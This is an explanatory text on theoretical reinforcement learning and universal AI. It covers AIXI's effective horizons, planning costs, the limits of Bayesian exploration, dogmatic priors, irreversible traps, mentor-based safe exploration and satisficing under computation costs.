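$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

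Here $\Gamma_t$ is the total weight of all rewards from turn $t$ onwards. With an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$, the share of this weight that remains after $k$ steps is $\gamma^k$, so the horizon is $\ln\varepsilon / \ln\gamma$, rounded up. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores rewards beyond its 1% horizon misjudges the value of a plan by at most 0.01.

| Weight of the reward on turn $t$ | Effective horizon at 1% |
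|---|---|
| $0.95^t$ | 90 steps |
| $0.99^t$ | 459 steps |
| $0.999^t$ | 4,603 steps |
| $1/t^2$ | about 99 times the agent's age |
| Equal until turn 1,000, then zero | 990 steps on turn 1, 99 steps on turn 901 |

The horizon in the fourth row grows as the agent gets older. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue that theories should allow for this, since people generally become less short-sighted with age.

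Hutter's original report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, calls the choice of horizon the model's "only significant arbitrariness". The choice of universal machine later turned out to be significant too, especially for agents with a finite lifetime.

### The cost of looking ahead

Planning takes a lot of computation even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, each step multiplies the number of possible futures by four. Looking 50 steps ahead means considering $4^{50}$ futures, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, which is roughly the number of operations that all the world's AI chips could perform in a year. With $\gamma = 0.99$, those 50 steps cover only about 40% of the discounted reward. Looking ahead to the full horizon of 459 steps would mean considering about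 $10^{276}$ futures. Lloyd estimates that the universe has performed $10^{120}$ operations in its history, which would be enough to look 199 steps ahead.

These figures count every history separately, which is often unnecessary. A chess player needs to know the position on the board but rarely the order of the moves that led to it. If an environment has 1,000 situations and the agent can always tell which one it is in, the agent can work backwards from the horizon and store the best value for each situation at each step. With two actions and two observations, planning 459 steps then takes about 1.8 million small calculations.

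AIXI can't use this shortcut because some of the programs it considers react to events from thousands of turns ago. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that no summary simpler than the full history is enough for the general problem.

### The combination lock

A planner can save work by looking only a few steps ahead, but it may then miss rewards that take longer to reach. Suppose there is a two-button combination lock with a 20-press code, like the earlier one except that each attempt must start again from the first press. Once open, the lock gives a reward of 1 on every turn. A planner that looks ten steps ahead predicts a reward of 0 on every branch, so even if it knows the code, it has no reason to start entering it.

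An agent that doesn't know the code also has to find it, and each extra press doubles the number of possible codes. The last two columns of the table below give the expected discounted reward from trying codes one by one until the lock opens, on a scale where a lock that is already open is worth 1.

| Presses in the code | Possible codes | Presses to try them all | Value, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Value, $\gamma = 0.999$ |
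|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 21 million | 0.000004 | 0.00005 |

If the agent can instead pull a lever that gives a reward of 0.05 every turn, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ it should try the five-press lock but not the ten-press lock. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it should also try the ten-press lock, but not the twenty-press lock. Making the horizon ten times longer adds only about three presses to the longest code worth trying. If the agent has a fixed last turn that comes before it could finish entering the code, the lock is worth nothing to it.

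The universal prior helps if the code has a pattern. AIXI would try "left, right, left, right" early because a short program generates it. But most 20-press codes have no description much shorter than the code itself, and the numbers in the table apply to those codes.

### Another meaning of "effective horizon"

In 2023 Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan used "effective horizon" to mean a different property, one that belongs to the task. It measures roughly how far ahead an agent must search to identify the best next action if it judges the positions at the end of its search by taking random actions from there.

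Suppose that for each possible sequence of the next $k$ actions, the agent needs $m$ random continuations to estimate how good it is. With $A$ actions per step, the effective horizon is the smallest achievable value of

$$k + \log_A m$$

Searching one step deeper therefore takes as much work as using $A$ times as many random continuations. For a task of $T$ steps without chance events, a simple method based on this kind of search needs about $T^2 \cdot A^H$ steps of experience, where $H$ is the effective horizon. A task with 100 steps, two actions and $H = 5$ would take about 320,000 steps, even though it has $2^{100}$ possible action sequences.

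The two horizons can differ greatly for the same task. If a game awards points often and random play roughly indicates which positions are good, $H$ may be 1 or 2, even when the agent's discount factor gives it a horizon of 459 steps. The twenty-press lock has an $H$ of about 20 whatever the discount factor, because random play almost never opens it.

Laidlaw and his colleagues tested the measure on 155 tasks without chance events, from standard benchmarks such as Atari games. They calculated the complete table of states for each task so they could compare predictions with the results of two widely used learning algorithms. Their measure matched these results better than earlier theoretical bounds did. The algorithms tended to succeed when the action that looks best under random play is the best one, and to fail otherwise.

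In a 2024 follow-up, Laidlaw, Banghua Zhu, Russell and Dragan extended the analysis to tasks with chance events. They found that a few rounds of improvement on the values from random play are enough to solve many of these tasks. Both studies mostly concern agents that begin by acting at random, whereas many current systems begin with a large pretrained model. But the 2023 study also found that the measure could predict the benefit of starting from a pretrained policy. If such a policy makes each correct press with probability 0.9, it opens the twenty-press lock in about one attempt in eight.

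### Why a Bayesian agent may stop exploring

AIXI's horizon also affects how much it explores. In the earlier example of a safe lever A and an uncertain lever B, trying B was worthwhile only if more than 32 turns remained. With discounting, trying B is worthwhile only if $1/(1-\gamma)$ is more than 32, so $\gamma$ must be above about 0.969.

An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ tries B once and learns which lever is better. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ pulls A instead. Since pulling A reveals nothing about B, this second agent makes the same choice on every later turn. If B is the better lever, it collects half the available reward forever, even though it makes no error in its reasoning.

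A more patient agent avoids this failure, but no amount of patience avoids every failure. Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010) that AIXI can be suboptimal, and that this also holds for infinite horizons and for any prior fixed in advance. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They state that, as a consequence, no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in the class of all computable environments, even on average over time.

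Lattimore and Hutter then showed that part of the difficulty affects other agents too. Suppose pressing "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing "down" gives 0. An agent that comes to act optimally in this world must eventually stop pressing "down" many times in a row. With $\gamma = 0.99$, there must be a turn after which it never presses "down" 29 times in a row.

A second world could be identical except that, after that turn, the 29th consecutive "down" and every further one give a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this, so it gets the same rewards in both worlds. Its value in the second world is 0.5, although about 0.75 is achievable. Therefore, no deterministic agent can approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment.

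There are two ways around this result:

- The agent can keep exploring forever but less and less often, so that its average performance approaches the optimum. Lattimore and Hutter constructed such an agent for ordinary discounting, although no computer can run it. They also proved that no such agent exists for a discount close to $1/t^2$. There the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so an exploration that lasts as long as the horizon takes up a fixed share of its life.
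- The agent can explore at random, so that no environment can be built around its fixed habits. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that approaches optimal behaviour itself, not just on average, as long as its horizon is bounded. The paper tentatively suggests that this is impossible with an unbounded horizon. Inq is incomputable too.

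Eventually approaching the best policy may not be worth the reward lost while exploring. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with one safe lever and many uncertain ones. Suppose the safe lever gives a reward of 0.995, one of 100 other levers gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a Bayesian agent keeps pulling the safe lever and loses 0.005 per turn compared with the best policy.

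An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks a possible world at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if that world were the real one. It finds the best lever but loses about 50 units of reward on the way. The Bayesian agent needs 10,000 turns to lose as much, and by then it discounts rewards so heavily that the difference doesn't matter to it. Someone who cares about the agent's total reward over a million turns would prefer Thompson sampling, so the disagreement here is about how much future rewards should count.

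### When the universal machine matters

The usual reply to worries about the choice of universal machine is that the choice changes program lengths by at most a constant. This is a good reply for prediction over a long time. On a deterministic sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most as many errors as there are bits in the shortest program for the sequence. If translating between two machines takes 1,000 bits, changing machines raises this limit by at most 1,000 errors, which is negligible over a billion predictions.

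However, a limit of 1,000 errors guarantees nothing over a lifetime of 500 predictions. Leike and Hutter note this problem and show that agents have a more serious one, because a bad prior can keep an agent from collecting the evidence that would correct that prior.

A dogmatic prior can be built around any computable policy, such as "always press left". A world that enforces this policy behaves exactly like the usual blend of all environments as long as the agent follows it. After the first departure, every reward is 0 forever. The dogmatic prior comes from a universal machine constructed to give this enforcing world far more weight than the usual blend.

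For example, suppose the enforcing world has 100 times the weight of the usual blend. The agent is then 99% sure that pressing right would end all its rewards, so it expects less than 0.01 reward from doing so. If it expects more than 0.01 from pressing left, it presses left. Its observations can't change the odds until it presses right, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then.

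By Leike and Hutter's figures, the constant is only about 7 bits, which is the extra length needed to run an ordinary program on this machine. A predictor that used the machine would make at most about 7 more errors over an infinite future, but an agent that used it could lose nearly all the reward it might have earned and never find out.

Leike and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the enforced policy predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI will do the same, although random guessing would get half of them right. They mention two exceptions that depend on the horizon. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts well, because threats about later rewards don't deter it. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if its horizon keeps growing and its environment belongs to a simple class in which it can always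 return to any situation.

### Every policy can be optimal for a finite lifetime

An agent with a dogmatic prior and an infinite future can still abandon the policy its prior favors if its expected reward falls low enough. In the example, it would consider pressing right once it expected less than 0.01 from pressing left. A finite lifetime lets the designer of the machine rule this out. A life of $m$ turns has only finitely many possible histories, so the designer can set the threshold below the lowest expected reward that any of them could produce. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any policy, some universal machine makes it the only optimal one for AIXI until the last turn.

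They also describe a machine that makes every policy equally good. If the agent lives for $m$ turns and has two actions to choose from on each, the machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as instructions for whether to swap the agent's action on each turn. All sets of instructions are equally likely, so the agent's choices have no effect on what it expects to happen. For a life of 1,000 turns, this machine has no programs of 1,000 bits or fewer, which makes it easy to reject as unnatural. The dogmatic machine is harder to reject this way because it can be very similar to an ordinary one.

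Hibbard (2008) had already shown, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, that the choice of machine can distort Legg and Hutter's intelligence score. He starts with any environment and builds a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" computes it. All other working programs must begin with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and the others together have almost none, so an agent's score is about half its value in that environment.

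His finite-time construction uses this against AIXI. AIXI's behaviour over its first $n$ turns fits into a finite table, even though no program can compute its behaviour in general. Someone with this table could write an environment that gives AIXI a reward of 0 on each of these turns and gives some rival agent a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 459$, these turns account for 99% of the total weight. If the other environments have a combined weight of 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.006 and the rival at least 0.495.

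This does not contradict the theorem that AIXI gets the top score, because Hibbard scores the agent on a different machine from the one used to define it. The construction also needs a large constant, since the table may take hundreds of bits, about as many as there are turns that matter. A bound that holds up to "only a constant" therefore gives no useful guarantee here.

### Is there a natural machine?

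An obvious remedy is to use an ordinary programming language instead of a rigged machine. In an ordinary language, a program that punishes pressing right is about as long as one that punishes pressing left, so these threats should roughly cancel out. This symmetry argument is plausible, but it isn't a theorem, and it doesn't determine which ordinary language to use. Leike and Hutter report that in 2010 Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. We could instead require short translations to and from some reference machine, but we would then face the same problem in choosing that machine.

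Hibbard considered weighting all environments of a given size equally instead of by program length. If the environments can never return to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, because past behaviour provides no information about the future. He therefore returned to program length, but proposed using an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, and setting a maximum program length as well as a minimum, which prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score. His choice of language relies on the observation that numerical programs describe the physical world well, which is knowledge that a universal prior was supposed to do without.

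A sensible reference machine would make AIXI's early guesses more reasonable and remove the absurd cases. Orseau's result would still apply, because it holds for every fixed prior.

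## What happens when a mistake cannot be undone?

An agent that tries a bad lever can usually go back to a good one, having lost a little reward and learned something. But some actions are irreversible, and an agent can't learn about those by trial and error.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has a lever that gives a reward of 0.5 on every turn and a button that it has never pressed. In one possible world, pressing the button gives a reward of 1 on that turn and every later turn, whatever the agent does next. In another, pressing it gives 0 forever. The two worlds are identical until the agent presses the button. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar problem "Heaven or Hell".

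Regret is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. The best policy is to press the button at once in Heaven and never to press it in Hell. The agent's regret over 1,000 turns is as follows.

| First press | Regret in Heaven | Regret in Hell |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0 | 500 |
| Turn 501 | 250 | 250 |
| Never | 500 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 500. In general, an agent that lives for $m$ turns and first presses the button on turn $\tau$ has a regret of $(\tau-1)/2$ in Heaven and $(m-\tau+1)/2$ in Hell, which add up to $m/2$. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the agent sees the same things in both worlds before the press. Its chance of first pressing on any given turn is therefore the same in both, and its expected regrets still add up to $m/2$. This means the expected regret is $m/4$ or more in at least one world, which is 250,000 over a million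 turns. Regret grows linearly with the number of turns in Hell if the policy has any chance of pressing, and in Heaven if it never presses.

This argument covers every policy, including incomputable ones. Computing power can change how an agent turns its history into an action, but it can't help the agent tell the two worlds apart here, because the history is the same in both. AIXI would press the button if it gave Heaven more weight than Hell. If the program for Hell were one bit shorter, AIXI would never press it. Using a different universal machine could reverse that result.

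In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) defines a trap as a state that makes regret grow in proportion to time once the agent enters it. Pressing the button in Hell leads to one. Kosoy points out that learning methods that keep exploring at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, if one of two actions is fatal and an agent picks between them at random on 1% of its turns, it has a 99% chance of being in the trap after 1,000 turns.

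### Optimal inside a trap

Since no agent can guarantee low regret in every environment, Lattimore and Hutter proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality. An agent with policy $\pi$ meets the strong version if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before turn $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of the agent's policy from then on, and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value that any policy could achieve from then on. The weak version requires only that the average of these differences over the agent's life approaches 0. There is also a version "in mean", in which the expected difference approaches 0. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling meets this one but not the strong version.

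All three versions compare the agent with the best policy *from its current position*. Once an agent has pressed the button in Hell, the best achievable value and the agent's own value are both 0, so the agent counts as optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes an extreme case, in which an agent that destroys itself on its first turn and gets a reward of 0 ever after still satisfies the strong version.

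An agent can also have very low regret without being asymptotically optimal. Suppose one lever always gives 1, another always gives 0, and an agent pulls the bad lever only on turns 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In its first million turns it makes 20 mistakes, for a regret of 20. But with a discount factor of 0.99, its value on each of those turns is at least 0.01 below the best possible. The agent never stops making these mistakes, so the difference does not converge to 0.

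### Recoverable environments

Leike and colleagues connected the two standards by restricting the environment. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbf{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbf{E}^{\pi}_\nu\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The first term is the value still achievable on turn $t$ if the agent has followed the best policy from the start. The second is the value still achievable if it has followed some other policy $\pi$ until then and now switches to the best one. The supremum selects the most damaging $\pi$. In a recoverable environment, even the worst past eventually makes almost no difference to what the agent can still achieve. Heaven is recoverable because an agent that hasn't pressed the button can still press it and get 1 on every turn from then on. Hell is not recoverable because an agent that has pressed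 the button can achieve only 0, while one that hasn't can achieve 0.5.

They then proved that an agent's regret over $m$ turns, divided by $m$, approaches 0 if three conditions hold:

- The environment is recoverable.
- The agent is asymptotically optimal in mean.
- The discount weights are all positive and keep falling, and the agent's effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from its current situation, and in a recoverable environment this is nearly as good as having acted well from the start. Thompson sampling's total regret therefore grows more slowly than time in recoverable environments. The theorem doesn't give a rate, so the average regret might take an extremely long time to become small.

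The usual fixed discount factor makes recoverability very demanding. Suppose one room in a building gives a reward of 1 per turn, and a careless agent can end up ten turns' walk away, earning nothing on the way back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, those ten turns account for about 9.6% of the discounted reward. That share is the same on turn ten million as on turn ten, so the gap in discounted reward between a careful past and a careless one never shrinks. The building is therefore not recoverable by the formal definition, although the agent can always walk back and loses only about ten units of reward.

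If the agent becomes more far-sighted with age, the ten turns matter less and less. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting the reward on turn $t$ by $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. The agent then loses about 5% of the achievable value to the walk on turn 10,000 and about 0.5% on turn one million, so the building becomes recoverable.

Discounting can also lead an agent into a trap that it fully understands. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for 20 turns and then 0 forever, while another gives 0.5 forever. With $\gamma = 0.95$, their normalized values are 0.64 and 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the first. After a million turns the agent has collected 20 units of reward instead of 500,000, and its regret keeps growing in proportion to time.

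### Why thorough exploration is fatal

An asymptotically optimal agent has no incentive to avoid traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved something worse, which is that such an agent has to keep trying dangerous things. Their argument has two premises:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
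- In the true environment, the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. They call this the No Heaven assumption.

The first step is to show that the agent must try everything over and over. Suppose an agent keeps getting the chance to press a red button but stops after five presses. There is another computable world that behaves identically until the sixth press, which leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it never makes the sixth press in the other world either. Whenever it has the chance to press there, it could achieve a value of 1, but its actual value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal in that world, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning covers longer sequences one action at a time, because an agent that keeps making the first nine moves of a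 sequence keeps getting the chance to make the tenth.

Now suppose the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to follow some course of action that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it. It must take infinitely many of these opportunities. Its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving them all is 0.

The agent escapes only if these opportunities stop coming, and Cohen and colleagues describe such an agent as incapacitated. The word suits an autopilot that couldn't crash the plane whatever it did, since it would have very little control over the plane. It doesn't suit a chess program, which plays no worse for being unable to destroy itself. The formal definition also covers an agent that becomes so robust that its chance of destroying itself, even if it tries, shrinks towards 0, although such robustness seems to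 be a strength.

The first premise is the most open to question. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* notes that no computable policy can meet the strong version in all computable environments, so nobody could build an agent that satisfies it. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long destruction will take. Its practical lesson is that if designers demand that an agent never miss a reward that one more attempt might bring, they are also demanding that it keep making dangerous attempts. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

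AIXI avoids this outcome because it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent whose discount factor is 0.9. It can take a safe action that always gives 0.5, or a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown turn and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that this turn never comes and 1/4 that the risky action works immediately. Trying the risky action once at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe one. But if the agent tries it on turn 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever work falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again.

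AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looked like a defect when lost reward was the only downside of exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world. But this tendency doesn't make AIXI safe, since AIXI will still press the button in Hell if its prior gives more weight to Heaven.

### Resets and reversible worlds

Most theorems about learning avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others assume that the agent returns to its starting point after each episode, as when a new game begins. A third approach, such as asymptotic optimality, does not count earlier errors and measures the agent only against what it could still have achieved.

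These assumptions are fine for a video game or an accurate simulator. Kosoy objects to making them for surgery, rescue work and expensive spacecraft, where a simulation may leave out details that prove fatal. Plaut and colleagues add that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

Another option is to give the agent the missing knowledge in advance, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. This works if somebody can write the list. The remaining methods apply when nobody can, but the agent can consult someone who behaves safely.

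### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, but it sometimes defers to the mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to 0. In a simple dangerous environment with a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

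Mentee can still gamble on a button it considers promising. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make such gambles less likely by changing how the agent chooses when it acts alone. Their agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

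For example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that it is in Heaven. AIXI would press the button, because pressing is worth 0.9 on average and pulling the lever only 0.5. If $\beta = 0.8$, the pessimistic agent keeps only the Heaven model and presses too. If $\beta = 0.95$, it has to keep both models. The worst result of pressing is then 0, so it pulls the lever.

A pessimistic agent would learn little by itself, so it also has a mentor. On each turn, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor again falls to 0.

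Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Designers choose a class of events, limited by how hard they are to compute. With probability as close to 1 as desired, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never make any given event in that class happen for the first time. The designers don't need to identify the event or even think of it, which is a large advantage over a list of forbidden actions. But the theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so the pessimism that prevents a new kind of accident may also keep the agent from producing a new cure. The agent is also intractable to compute in general, though Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its caution.

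Plaut and colleagues note a further weakness in the performance guarantee, which compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position. Like asymptotic optimality, it can therefore hold despite earlier disasters.

### Learning from what an advisor avoids

Kosoy proved a bound on regret that counts earlier disasters. On each turn, the agent can act itself or let an advisor act, and it sees what the advisor does. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap and that, in every state, it takes an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$, though it may choose poorly the rest of the time.

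The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and drops any that become too improbable. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor.

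This solves Heaven or Hell. Suppose the two worlds start out equally likely and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The agent won't press the button itself, because in Hell the advisor would never do so. It can instead delegate to the advisor and watch, which gives it evidence about its world that no amount of computation could provide. In Heaven, the advisor presses the button with a probability of more than 10% each time, and a single press proves that the world is Heaven. If the advisor has pulled the lever 44 times in a row, the probability of Heaven is below 1%.

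Kosoy measures regret with discounting, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its regret falls to a tenth, and it makes about ten times as many delegations.

The constants are large, however. With ten hypotheses, two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound stays above the trivial limit of 1 until $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds about 28 million turns, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The theorem also requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designers have to choose the discount factor in advance because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

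### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A surgeon never sees exactly the same patient twice, and an agent in that position would never stop asking if it had to ask about every new situation. Plaut and colleagues therefore allow infinitely many situations and let the agent apply what it learns in one to similar ones. They describe each situation by $n$ numbers, so the distance between any two can be measured. For a lifetime of $T$ turns, the agent does the following on each turn.

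1. It observes the situation, and an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action based on the mentor's past answers.
2. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which it needed help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance to that situation is more than $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, or there is no such situation, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks the mentor on a small random share of turns, to improve the learning algorithm.

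The method depends on an assumption called local generalization. Taking the action in situation $s$ that the mentor would take in situation $s'$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations, where $L$ is a constant. With $L = 2$ and a distance of 0.01, the chance changes by at most 0.02. A similar condition must hold for how actions affect the next situation.

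Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a bad measure of similarity, and a suitable measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or how the measure works, but it needs accurate distances. In practice this means reliably recognising unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge is a major open problem.

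They prove the following bounds:

$$\text{regret} = O\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d\log T+\tfrac1\sigma\big)\Big),\qquad \text{requests} = O\Big(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d+\tfrac1\sigma+\mathbf{E}[D^n]\big)\Big)$$

Here $d$ measures how varied the mentor's possible policies are, $\sigma$ is smaller when the environment can concentrate on a few awkward situations, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. Both bounds grow more slowly than $T$, so regret per turn and the share of turns with a request both approach 0.

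A case with $n = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ shows where the regret bound comes from. The agent makes about 32,000 random requests, which limit the learning algorithm to about 32 wrong proposals, times a factor for how hard the mentor is to predict. The agent acts on a wrong proposal only when the mentor chose the same action in a situation within a distance of 0.001 of the current one, so each wrong proposal adds at most $0.001L$ to the risk of catastrophe. Together they add about $0.032L$, times the same factor. A catastrophe loses at most a million turns of reward, so the regret is about $32{,}000L$, times that factor.

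Regret here means the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same place and then act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's reward is compared with what the mentor earns in Heaven, not with the best it could earn in Hell. This is the main improvement over asymptotic optimality. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first guarantee of this kind for environments with traps and infinitely many states.

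But the bounds get much weaker as the number of dimensions grows. The table leaves out the constant factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of turns with a request, over a million turns | Turns until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

An agent that needs 100 numbers to describe its situation would ask for help almost constantly, because it has to cover the whole space of situations with examples. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of that space, much as the number of programs grows with their length. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that a set of recorded examples could replace many of the requests.

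The methods differ most in what they assume.

| Method | Assumption about the world | Assumption about the helper | Long-run guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets or no traps | Every mistake is reversible | No helper | Near-optimal reward |
| Pessimism (Cohen and Hutter) | The agent's models include the true world | The agent's models include the mentor's policy | At least the mentor's value from the agent's current position |
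| Delegation (Kosoy) | Finitely many states and hypotheses | Avoids every trap and sometimes acts optimally | Near-optimal reward |
| Asking when unfamiliar (Plaut and colleagues) | Similar situations suit similar actions | Follows a policy from a known, learnable class | Nearly the mentor's reward from the start |

### Where does the mentor's knowledge come from?

Kosoy argues that avoiding traps always requires prior knowledge, but that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so it may be easier for an agent to consult a person than for the person to specify everything in advance.

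A mentor can pass on knowledge without being aware of it. Cohen and colleagues point out that some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated or unusual that a mentor would never try them, yet wouldn't recognise them as dangerous if an agent proposed them. An agent benefits from the mentor's habit of avoiding them if it explores only by letting the mentor act, but not if it explores freely while a supervisor stands by to block dangerous actions.

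However, the Heaven or Hell argument also applies to mentors. If nobody has ever pressed the button and nothing else distinguishes the worlds, a human advisor will behave the same way in both, so the advisor can't satisfy Kosoy's assumption, which requires pressing sometimes in Heaven and never in Hell. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee would still hold, but only because it compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor would press the button in Hell, an agent that does the same has no regret. If the mentor never presses, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would almost certainly never press either, and in Heaven it would miss half the available reward forever.

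People know about many traps because others have fallen into them. When someone dies from eating a poisonous mushroom, the neighbours learn not to eat it. Moore's experimenter with two identical boxes can likewise ruin one and apply the lesson to the other. Learning from others doesn't work for a mistake that would affect everyone at once, since no one would be left to act as mentor.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might also learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. This could work without a mentor wherever smaller harms signal larger ones, but the button in Hell comes with no smaller harm to learn from.

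## How can an agent be rational when thinking has a cost?

An antelope that compared every possible escape route would be eaten before it chose one. Ortega and Braun (2012) use this example in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* to show that the usual theory of rational choice leaves out the effort of deciding. In that theory, the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility (utility is the value of an outcome to the agent). AIXI is an extreme case of this omission. Since the 1950s, economists and computer scientists have proposed several theories that account for the effort.

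### Settling for good enough

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people usually set an aspiration level, a result they would be content with, and take the first option that reaches it instead of looking for the best one. He later called this satisficing. For instance, someone selling a house may accept the first offer above \$300,000 without estimating what every possible buyer would pay.

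Satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough, can be the best policy when searching has a cost. Ortega and Braun describe an urn of balls numbered 1 to 10. The player draws a ball, puts it back, and keeps the highest number seen so far. Most balls have mid-range numbers, while about 3.7% are 9s and 1.9% are 10s. Each draw costs 0.02.

| Draws | Expected highest number | After paying for the draws |
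|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.94 | 4.92 |
| 10 | 8.25 | 8.05 |
| 34 | 9.31 | 8.63 |
| 100 | 9.84 | 7.84 |

If the player has to fix the number of draws in advance, 34 is best. Drawing 100 times instead would raise the expected number by 0.53 but cost another 1.32.

A player who can stop at any time does better. One more draw gains 0.074 on average for a player holding an 8, which is more than the draw costs, but only 0.0185 for a player holding a 9, which is less. The best policy is therefore to satisfice with an aspiration level of 9, stopping at the first 9 or 10. This takes 18 draws on average and leaves 8.97 after costs.

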